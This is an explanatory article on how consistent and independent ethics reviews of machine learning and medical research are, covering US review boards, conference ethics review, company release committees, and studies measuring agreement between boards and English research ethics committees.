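# How consistent and how independent are ethics reviews of machine learning research?

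## What ethics review is and how to judge it

In an ethics review of machine learning research, people who did not make a study, paper or trained model examine it to find out whether it could harm anyone and whether it should go ahead. Universities have boards for this, the large conferences recruit reviewers, and some AI companies have committees. We can judge a review by whether a second panel would have reached the same decision and whether the first was free to reach an unwelcome one, because a review that fails either test is worth little.

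### Three kinds of review

The university board is the oldest of the three. Americans call it an institutional review board (IRB); its British and European counterpart is the research ethics committee (REC). An IRB works under the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects. The rule's current text is *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), in the government's online regulations (eCFR). The board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and a person with no tie to the institution. Researchers submit a plan before they start, and the board can approve it, require changes or reject it. University officials can stop a study the board has approved, but they cannot let a study go ahead without the board's approval.

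Conference review comes much later, after the paper is written. Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024), in *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, describe three ways to run it. Technical reviewers can consider ethics along with everything else, the more senior area chairs can do it, or the conference can recruit a separate committee to review papers that technical reviewers flag for ethical concerns. They recommend the separate committee because only its members would need thorough training. They accept that technical reviewers will miss some papers that should be flagged.

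NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has a separate pool of ethics reviewers. Each takes up to five papers and gives advice, according to the call for volunteers from NeurIPS (2026), but only the program committee can accept or reject a paper. At FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, the program chairs study each flagged paper themselves, may bring in extra reviewers, and make the final decision, according to FAccT (2026).

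A release committee inside an AI company decides, or advises on, whether to release a model to users. One example is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of its board of directors. Much of the evidence for such decisions comes from the company's own staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that internal teams typically assess risk in two stages, first the model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them. Outside assessors can supplement either stage.

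| | What it examines | When | Who reviews | Does the verdict bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University board (IRB) | A plan for research on human subjects | Before the study starts | Five or more members, at least one from outside the institution | Yes: nobody at the university can overrule a refusal |
| Conference ethics review | A finished paper, usually one with an ethics flag | Between submission and acceptance | Recruited ethics reviewers, or the conference's own chairs | Ethics reviewers advise; the chairs or program committee decide |
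| Company release committee | A model and the evidence on its risks and safeguards | Before release or a new use | Staff or directors, sometimes with outside assessors | Depends largely on the company's own rules |

### Why much machine learning research never reaches a board

The Common Rule covers research involving human subjects that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A company that spends its own money on a study is therefore outside the rule unless some agency regulates that study. Research here means a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator does one of two things:

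- obtains information or biospecimens through intervention or interaction with that individual; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyzes or generates identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens.

Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording, or that it would not become public.

Much machine learning research involves no such individual. *KNN Implementation Details Can Dramatically Change Performance* (2026) studies how programming choices affect a standard method for finding similar data points. NeurIPS requires authors to state on a checklist whether they obtained IRB approval. For this paper, its checklist correctly gives the answer "N/A", since the work involved no human subjects and no board would want to review it.

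Face recognition is a harder case. A photograph of a face can identify a living person, but one on the open web is arguably not private information. Even if it is, the rule exempts secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available. A team could train a system on millions of scraped faces and never need a board's full approval. In contrast, people are subjects in an experiment where a chatbot talks to them and researchers record what they do, because that is an interaction.

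Boards also read the word "about" narrowly. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that IRBs such as the one at Stanford, their own university, treat a project as outside their remit if its topic is an algorithm and not human behavior. They conclude that most AI research falls outside IRB review. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that NeurIPS did not require authors to use an IRB in 2022 because access to one varies so much between countries.

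If a study reaches a board, the board must judge whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits. Under the Common Rule, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", and the regulation gives effects on public policy as an example. This restriction matters a great deal for AI.

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on these rules, recommends that boards decide which harms to consider by "causal proximity", meaning how directly the harm comes from the research itself. For example, a study of aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders could stigmatize the families of young offenders. A board may weigh that harm because it would follow directly from the research or its results. The results might also lead a government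 to put such families under surveillance, but a board should not consider that harm because it would depend on later decisions by other people.

By this reasoning, a board could ask whether a face recognition study exposes the people in its photographs, but it could not refuse the study because police might later use the method. Yet many critics of AI research worry about this kind of misuse by others. SACHRP also concedes that research on data that identify nobody can harm a group even though it escapes review. It leaves sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors, among others, to address that harm.

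This gap is one reason conferences set up their own review. NeurIPS began its process in 2020 and describes its code of ethics as covering the broader societal and environmental impact of research. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) has reviewers consider whether a method could be used in weapons, extend surveillance or threaten people's livelihoods, which an IRB would mostly have to disregard.

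One weakness of conference review is that it happens late. By the time a paper is submitted, the researchers have chosen their data and built their system, and any harm may already have happened. Bernstein and colleagues tried reviewing research earlier. Their Ethics and Society Review at Stanford is a faculty panel that considers risks to society when researchers apply for a grant, and researchers receive the money only after completing the process. In its first year the panel handled 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said it had influenced the design of their project. This is encouraging, but it is the researchers' own account and there was no comparison group.

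### Measuring whether reviewers agree

Critics have long complained that review boards are inconsistent. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) notes a large literature that criticizes IRBs as unreliable and their outcomes as highly variable. Reliability means that different reviewers of the same thing reach the same result. A result includes at least a verdict and the reasons for it, and reviewers can agree on one but not the other.

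Two ethics panels can reach the same verdict for different reasons. For example, both might reject a dataset of faces, one because the people photographed did not consent and the other because the dataset would be useful for tracking protesters. A study that counted verdicts would record perfect agreement, but collecting new photographs with consent would satisfy only the first panel. Panels also sometimes write down the same worries and reach different verdicts, with one asking for changes and the other rejecting the work. Researchers know much more about verdicts than about reasons. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) gathered 198 empirical studies of research ethics review. It found that 61 of them looked at variation between committees, and that there was far less work on why committees decide as they do.

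The simplest measure of agreement on verdicts is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two panels give the same answer. It is easy to understand but very easy to misread when one answer is rare, as ethics flags are. At NeurIPS, 4.37% of submissions received an ethics flag in 2022 and 3.77% in 2023 (NeurIPS, 2023).

Suppose committees A and B review the same 100 papers. A flags two, B flags three, and they flag none in common. Their raw agreement is 95% because neither flagged the other 95 papers, yet they didn't agree on a single problem paper. A third committee that flagged nothing, without reading any of the papers, would have a higher raw agreement with B, at 97%.

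Kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two committees would agree if each flagged papers at random, at its own rate. Both would flag a given paper with probability 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, and both would pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.9506. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.9512, which is slightly higher than the committees' actual agreement of 0.95. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about −0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

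The same 95% can come from very different committees:

| Papers A flags | Papers B flags | Papers both flag | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 95.1% | −0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 95% | 93.2% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 51 | 48 | 95% | 50.0% | 0.90 |

Kappa is also fragile when it comes from 100 papers and flags are this rare. The only change from the first row to the second is that both committees now flag a paper they both used to pass, and that moves kappa from −0.02 to 0.26. It helps to look at the plain counts as well. In the second row, the committees flagged six different papers between them, and both flagged one of them.

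### Agreement is not correctness

Validity means that the result is right, and it is separate from reliability. Two IRBs that follow the Common Rule will both disregard a study's long-range effects. If the danger lies in those effects, both IRBs will miss it, even if they agree completely.

If each paper has one right verdict, then when two panels give opposite answers, one of them must be wrong. So if they split on 20% of papers, their error rates average at least 10%, even if we don't know which panel was wrong each time. But some papers may not have one right verdict. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) has reviewers consider whether a concern depends on cultural context and may not be a worldwide issue. Two panels from different countries could therefore disagree without either being wrong.

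Measuring validity directly is much harder, because it requires knowing the right answer. Nicholls and colleagues found no gold standard for evaluating ethics review, and no controlled trials of its procedures among the 198 studies they examined. Sixteen of the studies discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none explicitly defined these terms in a way that researchers could measure. The evidence on ethics review is therefore mostly about consistency, which researchers can observe.

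### Independence and the power to block

A reviewer has a conflict of interest when money, employment or future access gives them a reason to favor one verdict. Most existing rules deal with ties between individuals. Under the Common Rule, a board member with a conflicting interest in a project may give the board information about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. The NeurIPS handbook (2026) treats any family or close personal relationship, a doctoral adviser or advisee, and co-authors on research articles from the last three years as personal conflicts.

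Rules like these do not address whether the reviewing body as a whole is independent. Every member of a university's board could be a stranger to the researcher, and almost all of them could still work for the university that wants the grant. Four questions help assess the body's independence: who appoints the reviewer, who pays, who decides what the reviewer sees, and who decides what the public gets to read.

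Appointment is the most obvious of these. In a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, described the usual practice in AI as one where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". A third-party reviewer is a person or organization outside the developer, but the developer may still choose and pay that reviewer. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies pay into a common fund. Assessors would then no longer depend on the one company they are assessing, though the money would still come from the industry.

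Even an assessor with secure funding can judge only what the developer lets them examine. Independent auditors can typically use only a model's public interface, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, and developers rarely show them the training data or code. Questioning the model and studying its answers is useful, but auditors still have to guess what caused those answers. Brundage and co-authors from many institutions (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food.

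At NeurIPS, authors whose papers are accepted choose whether the ethics reviews become public. One fair reason for this is that a public flag could expose authors to attack over a concern that turns out to be unfounded. But outsiders then see only the reviews that authors were willing to show, which makes it hard to check how consistent the reviewers are.

A reviewer's power to block research is separate from its independence, and none of the four tests covers it. A university usually appoints its own IRB and pays for its staff, yet the board can stop a study. An ethics reviewer at NeurIPS may have no connection with the authors but can only advise. The Stanford panel was in between, since it could recommend against a grant but the funding program made the final decision. An IRB may also need more people to refuse a study than to approve it. Under the Common Rule's expedited procedure, which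 is for minimal-risk research and minor changes, one experienced member can approve a study alone, but a refusal requires the full procedure, with a majority of the board present.

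## Identical protocols sent to American review boards

A university board can stop a study, so it matters whether a second board would have stopped it too. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because a machine learning study with human subjects usually goes before only one university's board. Until recently, a medical study that recruited patients at 40 American hospitals often went before 40 boards, so researchers could compare the boards' decisions.

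### Three flawed protocols in 1982

Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz reported the best-known test in *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982). They prepared three protocols, the written plans that boards review, and sent all three to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges. Twenty-two boards took part. Each protocol raised serious ethical issues, had a flawed scientific design and included an incomplete consent form.

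The boards generally agreed on withholding approval but gave different reasons. They also applied different standards to the ethics, the design and the consent forms. Most objected to the consent forms but did not consistently identify what was wrong with them, according to the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, a digest of research on boards.

Goldman and Katz pointed out that researchers could have got flawed research approved by making the changes a board requested. A board that withholds approval normally tells the researchers what to change. If they make those changes and resubmit, the board will probably approve the study, along with any flaw it failed to mention.

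Even when nearly all boards refuse a study, they can still miss much of what is wrong with it. Suppose a protocol has three serious flaws, and each board has a 60% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others.

- A board withholds approval if it notices at least one flaw. The probability is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, so about 21 of 22 boards would refuse.
- A board notices all three flaws with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. That is about five boards of the 22.
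- Two boards give the same list of objections with probability (0.6² + 0.4²)³, or about 14%.

More than three-quarters of these boards would end up approving a study with a serious flaw if they noticed nothing new on the second reading, even though a count of their verdicts would make them look excellent.

The experiment has some weaknesses. All three protocols were bad, so it cannot show whether the boards would have treated a good one differently. Boards often ask for changes anyway: a survey of 61 institutions in the 1970s, which the National Academies also summarize, found that boards modified or wanted more information about half of all projects. Ten of the 32 boards did not take part, and those that did had agreed to be studied, so they may have been more careful than usual. (Government investigators later sent a fictitious trial to three boards without warning them.)

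Accounts of the result also conflict. According to the National Academies' digest, a "substantial number" of boards approved the flawed designs, which is hard to reconcile with the account that boards generally withheld approval. Both could be true if many boards accepted a protocol's design but rejected the protocol for another reason, such as its consent form.

The chair of one participating board challenged Goldman and Katz in print, arguing that boards did not need more regulation to make them consistent and that judging a study's scientific design was not part of their job. The second objection matters more for interpreting the results, because a board that does not consider itself responsible for judging design will not mention even obvious design flaws.

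Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues (1993), in *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards*, report that psychologists on their own committee at the American Psychological Association also disagreed about whether boards should consider technical matters. The Common Rule gives Goldman and Katz some support, since it requires boards to check that a study minimizes risk by using procedures "consistent with sound research design". A study too badly designed to answer its question exposes its subjects to risk for no purpose.

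### One study at many hospitals

Later researchers didn't need to invent protocols. They ran real studies at many sites and recorded what each board did.

*Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman et al., 2001) compared 16 boards that had reviewed the same trial, which tested whether patients with acute lung injury did better when a ventilator pushed less air into their lungs with each breath. One board waived the requirement for informed consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed the researchers to enroll prisoners.

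The consent forms are the most telling part because federal regulations list the basic elements a form should contain. This gave researchers a rare chance to compare the boards with an outside standard as well as with each other. Only three of the 16 approved forms had all the elements. Six lacked one, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The forms' reading levels also ranged from eighth grade to college.

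Other studies looked at the type of review. An American board can declare a study exempt from most of the rules, give it an expedited review by as few as one experienced member, or send it to the full board. This choice determines how many people examine the study before it starts.

Elaine Larson, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, led a study of how working conditions in intensive care affect the safety of patients and staff. It used a survey of nurses, Medicare data on discharged patients and hospital records. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* reports that 68 hospitals took part. Fourteen considered the study exempt, 12 required a full board review, and most of the others expedited it. Larson's group concluded that the study qualified for expedited review under federal criteria, which would mean that more than a third of the hospitals chose the wrong procedure. Approval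 took from 1 to 303 days. The median was 30 days for expedited reviews and 25 for full ones.

Lee Green and colleagues had a similar experience with an observational study at 43 primary care clinics of the Department of Veterans Affairs, which they describe in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). They designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only 10 sites gave it expedited review. Thirty-one sent it to the full board, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky. Most sites asked for at least one resubmission, usually over the wording of the consent form. Twelve sites requested changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted.

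Smaller studies show the same pattern. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) follows a hospital improvement project through 14 boards. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* describes a trial of online teaching modules at seven medical schools, where one board required written consent in addition to the online consent that the others accepted.

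The last column of this table gives the chance that two boards picked at random from a study handled it in the same way.

| Study | Exempt | Expedited | Full board | Rejected | Two boards agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson's 68 hospitals | 14 | about 40 | 12 | 0 | about 44% |
| Green and colleagues, 43 clinics | 1 | 10 | 31 | 1 | 56% |
| Patel and colleagues, 14 boards | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 74% |
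| *Medical students as human subjects in educational research*, 7 schools | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

Kappa isn't useful for these figures because every board reviewed the same single study, which makes the agreement expected by chance almost identical to the agreement observed. Kappa requires several studies, some deserving more scrutiny than others, so that boards can distinguish between them.

Another weakness of this evidence is that Larson, Green and Patel were all reporting on boards that had reviewed their own work, and in some cases delayed it. *Variation in institutional review board responses to a standard protocol* (Stair and colleagues, 2001) used surveys of investigators to describe how 44 boards handled one clinical trial. The counts of exempt and full reviews are probably sound, but a researcher who has waited nine months for an answer is not neutral, so we should be more careful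 with researchers' opinions about which demands were pointless.

### How often boards reach opposite verdicts

One board sometimes approves what another rejects. Rosnow and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Stephen Ceci and others in which a proposal approved without amendment at one university was often amended, or even rejected, at another in the same city.

Sarah Edwards, Tracey Stone and Teresa Swift reviewed the literature in *Differences between Research Ethics Committees* (2007). Of 26 articles that reported discrepancies between committees, only five reported some committees approving what others had rejected. The other disagreements were mostly about what changes to require, what the consent form should contain and which type of review to use.

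The level of agreement between sites in Green's study depends heavily on which decision is compared. Of the 43 sites, 42 let the study go ahead in some form, so two sites picked at random would agree on that verdict 95% of the time. They would agree on how to handle the study only 56% of the time.

The count of five in 26 may be too low, though. Silverman's 16 boards all belonged to hospitals taking part in the trial, and Larson's 68 hospitals had all enrolled in the study. If a board had refused either study, its hospital would probably have dropped out and never appeared in the results. Researchers who sample this way can easily find different consent forms but will often miss opposite verdicts. The count is also biased upward, because researchers who got the same answer from every board had little reason to publish it.

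Disagreement over the type of review also matters. If one university exempts a study and another sends it to the full board, both may let it proceed, but only the second has had a committee discuss its risks. Machine learning studies that use public data about people often depend on an exemption, so this inconsistency can affect them.

### Why boards differ

The usual defense of having many local boards is that communities differ, and a local board knows what its own community would accept. If differences between communities were the main cause of disagreement between boards, much of that disagreement would be reasonable.

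Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of boards for about two hours each. They came from 34 institutions, chosen from a list of those with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Many said that local boards reflect community values, but none gave a clear example of two communities whose values differed. One chair in a rural area said that it was harder to recruit people there for invasive research. The chair's reasons were that people knew less about research and that some would have to drive three hours to take part, which are not differences in values.

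Klitzman concluded that disagreements between boards had more to do with each institution's culture and history, and with the personalities of chairs and outspoken members. For example, a university that has been through a federal audit may become more cautious. This is Klitzman's interpretation of interviews, and he did not test it by giving the boards the same protocol. Still, the interviewees all supported local review, and even they could not offer better evidence for its main justification.

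They had a stronger case on local knowledge. One interviewee described a study of parenting skills meant to help young mothers living alone, many of them poor. The researchers planned to run it at a private hospital, but the local board knew that the hospital did not treat poor patients, so the mothers who needed the help most would never have heard about the study. The board asked the researchers to advertise it at other clinics. A board in another state could easily have missed the problem, because nothing in the protocol revealed it.

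Personal values probably also play a part. Rosnow and colleagues describe a 1991 survey in which psychologists judged the ethical costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who gave more weight to the costs tended to be women, to have more recent doctorates and to work in service-oriented jobs. Those who gave more weight to the benefits tended to be men who had held doctorates in basic research fields for longer. A board's verdict could therefore depend on who sits on it, although the survey asked individuals, and a group that discusses a case may judge it differently.

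Marjorie Speers, who then ran the main US body that accredits research protection programs, said in *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* that some variation is necessary because institutions serve different patients. Other variation, she said, comes from boards that don't know the regulations well, and she thought this mostly explained disagreements about exempt and expedited review. Training could reduce those disagreements, but it would do less to reduce the variation that a forceful chair causes.

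### Whether review protects anyone

All of this evidence is about reliability. None of it tells us whether review makes research safer for the people who take part.

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Lura Abbott and Christine Grady, 2011) found 43 empirical studies of American boards, on topics such as membership, cost, speed and variation. It found no published study that had measured whether review protects participants.

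In 2023, the federal government still had no agreed measure of how effective review boards were. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that year that the two agencies overseeing the boards had not assessed how effective the boards were, according to *The Problem*, a University of Pennsylvania page by researchers who study board quality. GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together to examine ways of measuring effectiveness, according to a statement by PRIM&R (2023), an association for people who work in research ethics.

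Inspections do not fill the gap. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) counts about 2,300 boards in the United States and reports that one of the agencies that inspect them aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. Inspectors check only whether a board follows federal rules.

It is hard to measure how well review protects people. Serious injuries in research are uncommon, so a comparison would need a very large number of studies, and it would be wrong to let risky ones skip review for the sake of comparison. A more practical approach would be to repeat Goldman and Katz's experiment with some sound protocols mixed in, and count how many planted flaws each board finds and how many good studies it obstructs. This would measure only whether boards notice problems, which is one part of protecting people, but it would be a much better test than counting days to approval.

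### One board for every site

The United States responded to inconsistency by using fewer boards. The National Cancer Institute was early to adopt a central one. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002) argues for this approach, citing a government finding that local boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise". Central review spread slowly at first because local boards did not have to use it. In 2018, NIH began requiring a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and in 2020 the revised Common Rule extended the requirement to most federally supported multi-site research.

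Review by a single central board removes a lot of duplicated work. Larson saw no reason for "two or three or four or 68 reviews of the identical protocol". Klitzman cites one study in which central boards saved time, effort and money, but the study did not assess the quality of their reviews.

Using a single board removes the visible inconsistency, whether or not the board is any good. If Green's study had gone to only one of the 43 boards, the outcome would still have depended on which board the researchers happened to get, but nobody would have been able to see that. The board that called the study too risky would have kept every clinic from taking part, while the one that exempted it would have left it without a proper review anywhere. Klitzman's interviewees made a similar complaint about the central boards they had dealt with, whose quality they thought varied widely with the membership.

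Several boards also have more chances to notice a danger than one board does. If each board has a 60% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of five independent boards will is 99%. This overstates what the old system achieved, because a warning from one board did not bind the other four. A single board with more time and expertise might also do much better than 60%. Whether the change made research safer depends on how these two effects compare, and nobody has measured either.

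The single board also needs a way to learn what local boards used to know. SMART IRB, a federally funded platform, offers a form for this with three questions about local conditions, covering relevant state laws, the age of majority, and community or cultural differences among the people to be studied. None is directly about which patients a hospital accepts, the fact that mattered in the parenting study.

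The change has also made boards harder to study, since fewer studies now go to many boards. Researchers can instead observe single boards at work, if the boards allow it. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers asked 49 boards to let them observe meetings or interview staff. Only 20 agreed to either, and the four largest commercial boards all refused.

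## One study before many English committees

In England, a medical study that runs at many hospitals needs approval from only one research ethics committee, so disagreement between committees normally stays hidden. The Health Research Authority (HRA), the public body that coordinates 67 of these committees, reveals it by sending the same study to many committees.

### The Shared Ethical Debate exercises

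An English committee has up to 18 members, some of whom work in medicine or medical research. It meets once a month and considers about six studies in four hours. Its opinion on a study can be favorable, unfavorable or provisional. The most common is provisional, which means the researchers must answer questions or make changes before the committee decides.

In a Shared Ethical Debate (ShED) exercise, the HRA gets researchers' permission to send their real application, which has already received its final opinion, to about 20 committees. Each committee reviews it at an ordinary meeting and sends back its minutes. The HRA uses the comparison to plan training and guidance. At the HRA's request, Trace and Kolstoe (2017) analyzed two of these exercises in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*.

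Exercise 19 used a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. Of the 15 committees, nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavorable one. Ten raised the risk of worsening infections or side effects from the herbs, and five wanted evidence that the UK medicines regulator had approved the herbs. The minutes do not show why some committees refused the trial while others with similar worries only asked for changes.

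Exercise 20 used a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborn babies who sleep alongside their parents. Fifteen of the 20 committees gave a provisional opinion and five an unfavorable one. The five rejected the study on safety grounds or because it would include vulnerable young mothers. Some of the other committees thought the study had to include these mothers to be useful.

The setting was artificial, though. The committees knew that the HRA was comparing them, and Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some overcompensated while others made oddly few comments. The committees also could not question the researchers, whom they would normally invite to the meeting. The herbal medicine team had worked hard to find a regulated supply of herbs, and a short conversation might have reassured some of the committees that doubted it.

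### A test the committees did not know about

Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) dealt with both problems in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial* by running what Trace and Kolstoe call a "mystery shopper" exercise. They were specialists in newborn medicine at Imperial College London who wanted to run a trial called WHEAT. Some doctors stop a premature baby's milk feeds during a blood transfusion and others continue them. WHEAT would compare the two practices to see which leads to fewer cases of a gut disease that kills about a third of the babies who get it.

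The HRA asked 88 committees whether they would take part in a comparison, without saying which application they would review. Twenty-seven agreed, and the researchers used 12 of them. Four committee coordinators noticed that the same application had gone to several places, so the HRA explained the test to them in confidence. The researchers attended some of the meetings, were available by phone for the others, and standardized their written answers so that every committee had the same information. The main weakness is that fewer than a third of the committees volunteered, and those that did may have been unusually confident in their own reviews.

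WHEAT had four features meant to make the trial cheaper or easier to recruit for:

- The researchers would take all their data from the babies' existing electronic records.
- Parents would get an information sheet of only two pages.
- The sheet would tell parents that taking part might be safer than ordinary care.
- Staff would enroll every eligible baby unless the parents opted out.

All 12 committees accepted the use of electronic records, which much medical machine learning also depends on. Most objected to the sentence about safety, but nearly all of those accepted a milder version. One committee wanted the information sheet rewritten to cover everything in the national guidance, while another found it too long.

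The committees disagreed most seriously about opting out. Four raised no concerns about it. Four others wanted more justification or a better record of what parents had decided. The remaining four objected to the principle and thought parents should have to actively agree. One of these changed its mind after the researchers sent more evidence, and the other three refused the trial. One of the three called the procedure "recruitment without consent". Another accepted that opting out could be justified in some studies but did not explain why WHEAT was different.

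WHEAT therefore ended with nine favorable opinions and three unfavorable ones. Trace and Kolstoe give the same totals in their results, but when discussing limitations they write that every provisional opinion became favorable once the researchers could correspond with the committees. That cannot be right, because Gale and colleagues, who ran the test, list two committees that refused after corresponding with them.

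### How often two committees agree

If we pick two committees at random from the same exercise, the chance that they gave the same opinion is the number of agreeing pairs divided by the number of possible pairs. Exercise 19 had 15 committees, which make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. The nine committees that gave provisional opinions make 36 agreeing pairs, and the six that gave unfavorable opinions make 15. The chance is therefore 51/105, or 49%.

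| Study | Opinions | Pairs that agree | Two committees agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise 19, herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavorable | 51 of 105 | 49% |
| Exercise 20, sleep boxes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavorable | 115 of 190 | 61% |
| WHEAT, final opinions | 9 favorable, 3 unfavorable | 39 of 66 | 59% |

The result for exercise 19 is about the worst possible. When 15 committees choose between two opinions, the lowest possible figure is 47%, from an eight-to-seven split.

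The WHEAT figure is not directly comparable with the others because it uses final opinions. At the earlier stage, 11 of the 12 WHEAT committees had asked for written answers and one had refused, so two committees would have agreed 83% of the time. Agreement fell to 59% because the committees then had to decide whether the answers were good enough. Trace and Kolstoe think the ShED committees would probably have given different final opinions if they could have talked to the researchers. That is plausible, but WHEAT suggests that those opinions might not have been any more alike.

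A single contentious study can also make committees look less consistent than they usually are. In *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, Angell, Sutton and colleagues avoided this by sending 18 applications to the same three committees in the English Midlands in 2004 and early 2005. Each applicant received a letter from one committee. The other two committees received the application as an unlabeled dummy among their ordinary work, although members may sometimes have guessed it was a dummy.

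All three committees gave the same opinion on 11 of the 18 applications. Two committees picked at random agreed 76% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 66% agreement because most opinions were provisional. The resulting kappa is 0.286. With so few applications, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.73, so the true level of agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to quite good.

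Six of the applications received at least one refusal, but only one was refused by all three committees. One committee made five of the nine refusals, yet it was also the only one to approve an application outright. An applicant whose study had a serious problem would have had a good chance of avoiding refusal by applying to a different committee.

### Scoring the reasons

The HRA has run more than 20 ShEDs. Trace and Kolstoe report in *Reviewing code consistency is important* that the committees' decisions have become more consistent over that time, but their reasons still vary widely. Goldman and Katz found much the same with American boards in 1982.

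To put a number on this, Trace and Kolstoe sorted the comments in each committee's minutes into themes, such as side effects or insurance. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees in the exercise raised it. Each committee then gets a consistency score:

consistency score = top themes the committee raised / all themes the committee raised

Committee 2 in exercise 19 raised 35 themes, five of them top themes, so its score is 5/35, or 0.14. The highest score was 0.60, for a WHEAT committee that raised ten themes, six of them top themes. The mean was 0.23 for exercise 19, 0.35 for exercise 20 and 0.32 for WHEAT. So at least 65% of the themes an average committee raised were ones that most other committees reading the same application did not mention.

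Many of these themes were minor. The committees in exercise 19 raised 130 themes between them. Only eight were top themes, and 37 of the others were about the information sheet for participants. A committee typically has 45 minutes for a study, and Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees spend much of this time on less significant issues.

They attribute the low mean in exercise 19 to how contentious herbal medicine is. But some of the gap between the two exercises comes from how they counted top themes. Their list for exercise 20 includes four themes that exactly half of the committees raised, which does not fit their definition. Leaving these out would remove 40 of the 173 times a committee raised a top theme and lower the mean from 0.35 to roughly 0.27. Exercise 19 had an odd number of committees, so exactly half of them could not have raised a theme.

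A more serious problem is that the score measures agreement with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. If the highest-scoring WHEAT committee had also spotted a real hazard that every other committee missed, its score would have dropped from 0.60 (6/10) to 0.55 (6/11). Typos and formatting in the information sheet were a top theme in exercise 20, so a committee could raise its score by commenting on them.

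A thorough committee can also score badly. Committee 1 in exercise 19 raised seven of the eight top themes but scored 0.19 because it raised 37 themes in all. Committee 14 raised four of the top themes and scored 0.44, the best in the exercise, because it raised only nine themes. Most people would rather have committee 14 review their study, though a patient in the trial might prefer the more thorough review from committee 1.

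The score also doesn't measure what committees think about a theme. All 12 WHEAT committees mentioned opting out, which counts as complete agreement, even though three of them refused the trial over this issue. A low score is a good reason to read a committee's minutes, but it isn't evidence that the committee does its job badly.

### Whether inconsistency is a fault

The main argument against inconsistency is that similar cases should be treated alike. All 12 committees received the same WHEAT application, so nothing in the trial can explain why nine approved it and three refused. Normally only one committee would have reviewed it, and one picked at random from these 12 would have had a one in four chance of refusing. Gale and colleagues write that inconsistency "serves neither patients nor researchers well" and could damage trust.

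Inconsistency also makes a refusal less likely to stop a study if researchers can apply to another committee. Gale and colleagues advise researchers who think a committee's concerns are unjustified to defend their study in writing and, if that fails, to resubmit it elsewhere. If WHEAT had gone to two of the 12 committees in turn, and the second had ignored the first one's opinion, the chance of two refusals would have been 3/12 × 2/11, or about 5%.

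In *Research ethics committees: Differences and moral judgement* (2004), Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin defended some inconsistency between committees. They argued that different populations may need different decisions, that reasonable people can weigh moral values differently, and that a fair process may matter more than a uniform outcome. In Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, Griffen Allen gives an example of a local difference. Losing the ability to do strenuous exercise might matter more to soldiers than to elderly patients, so a board that mostly serves soldiers could reasonably take that risk more seriously.

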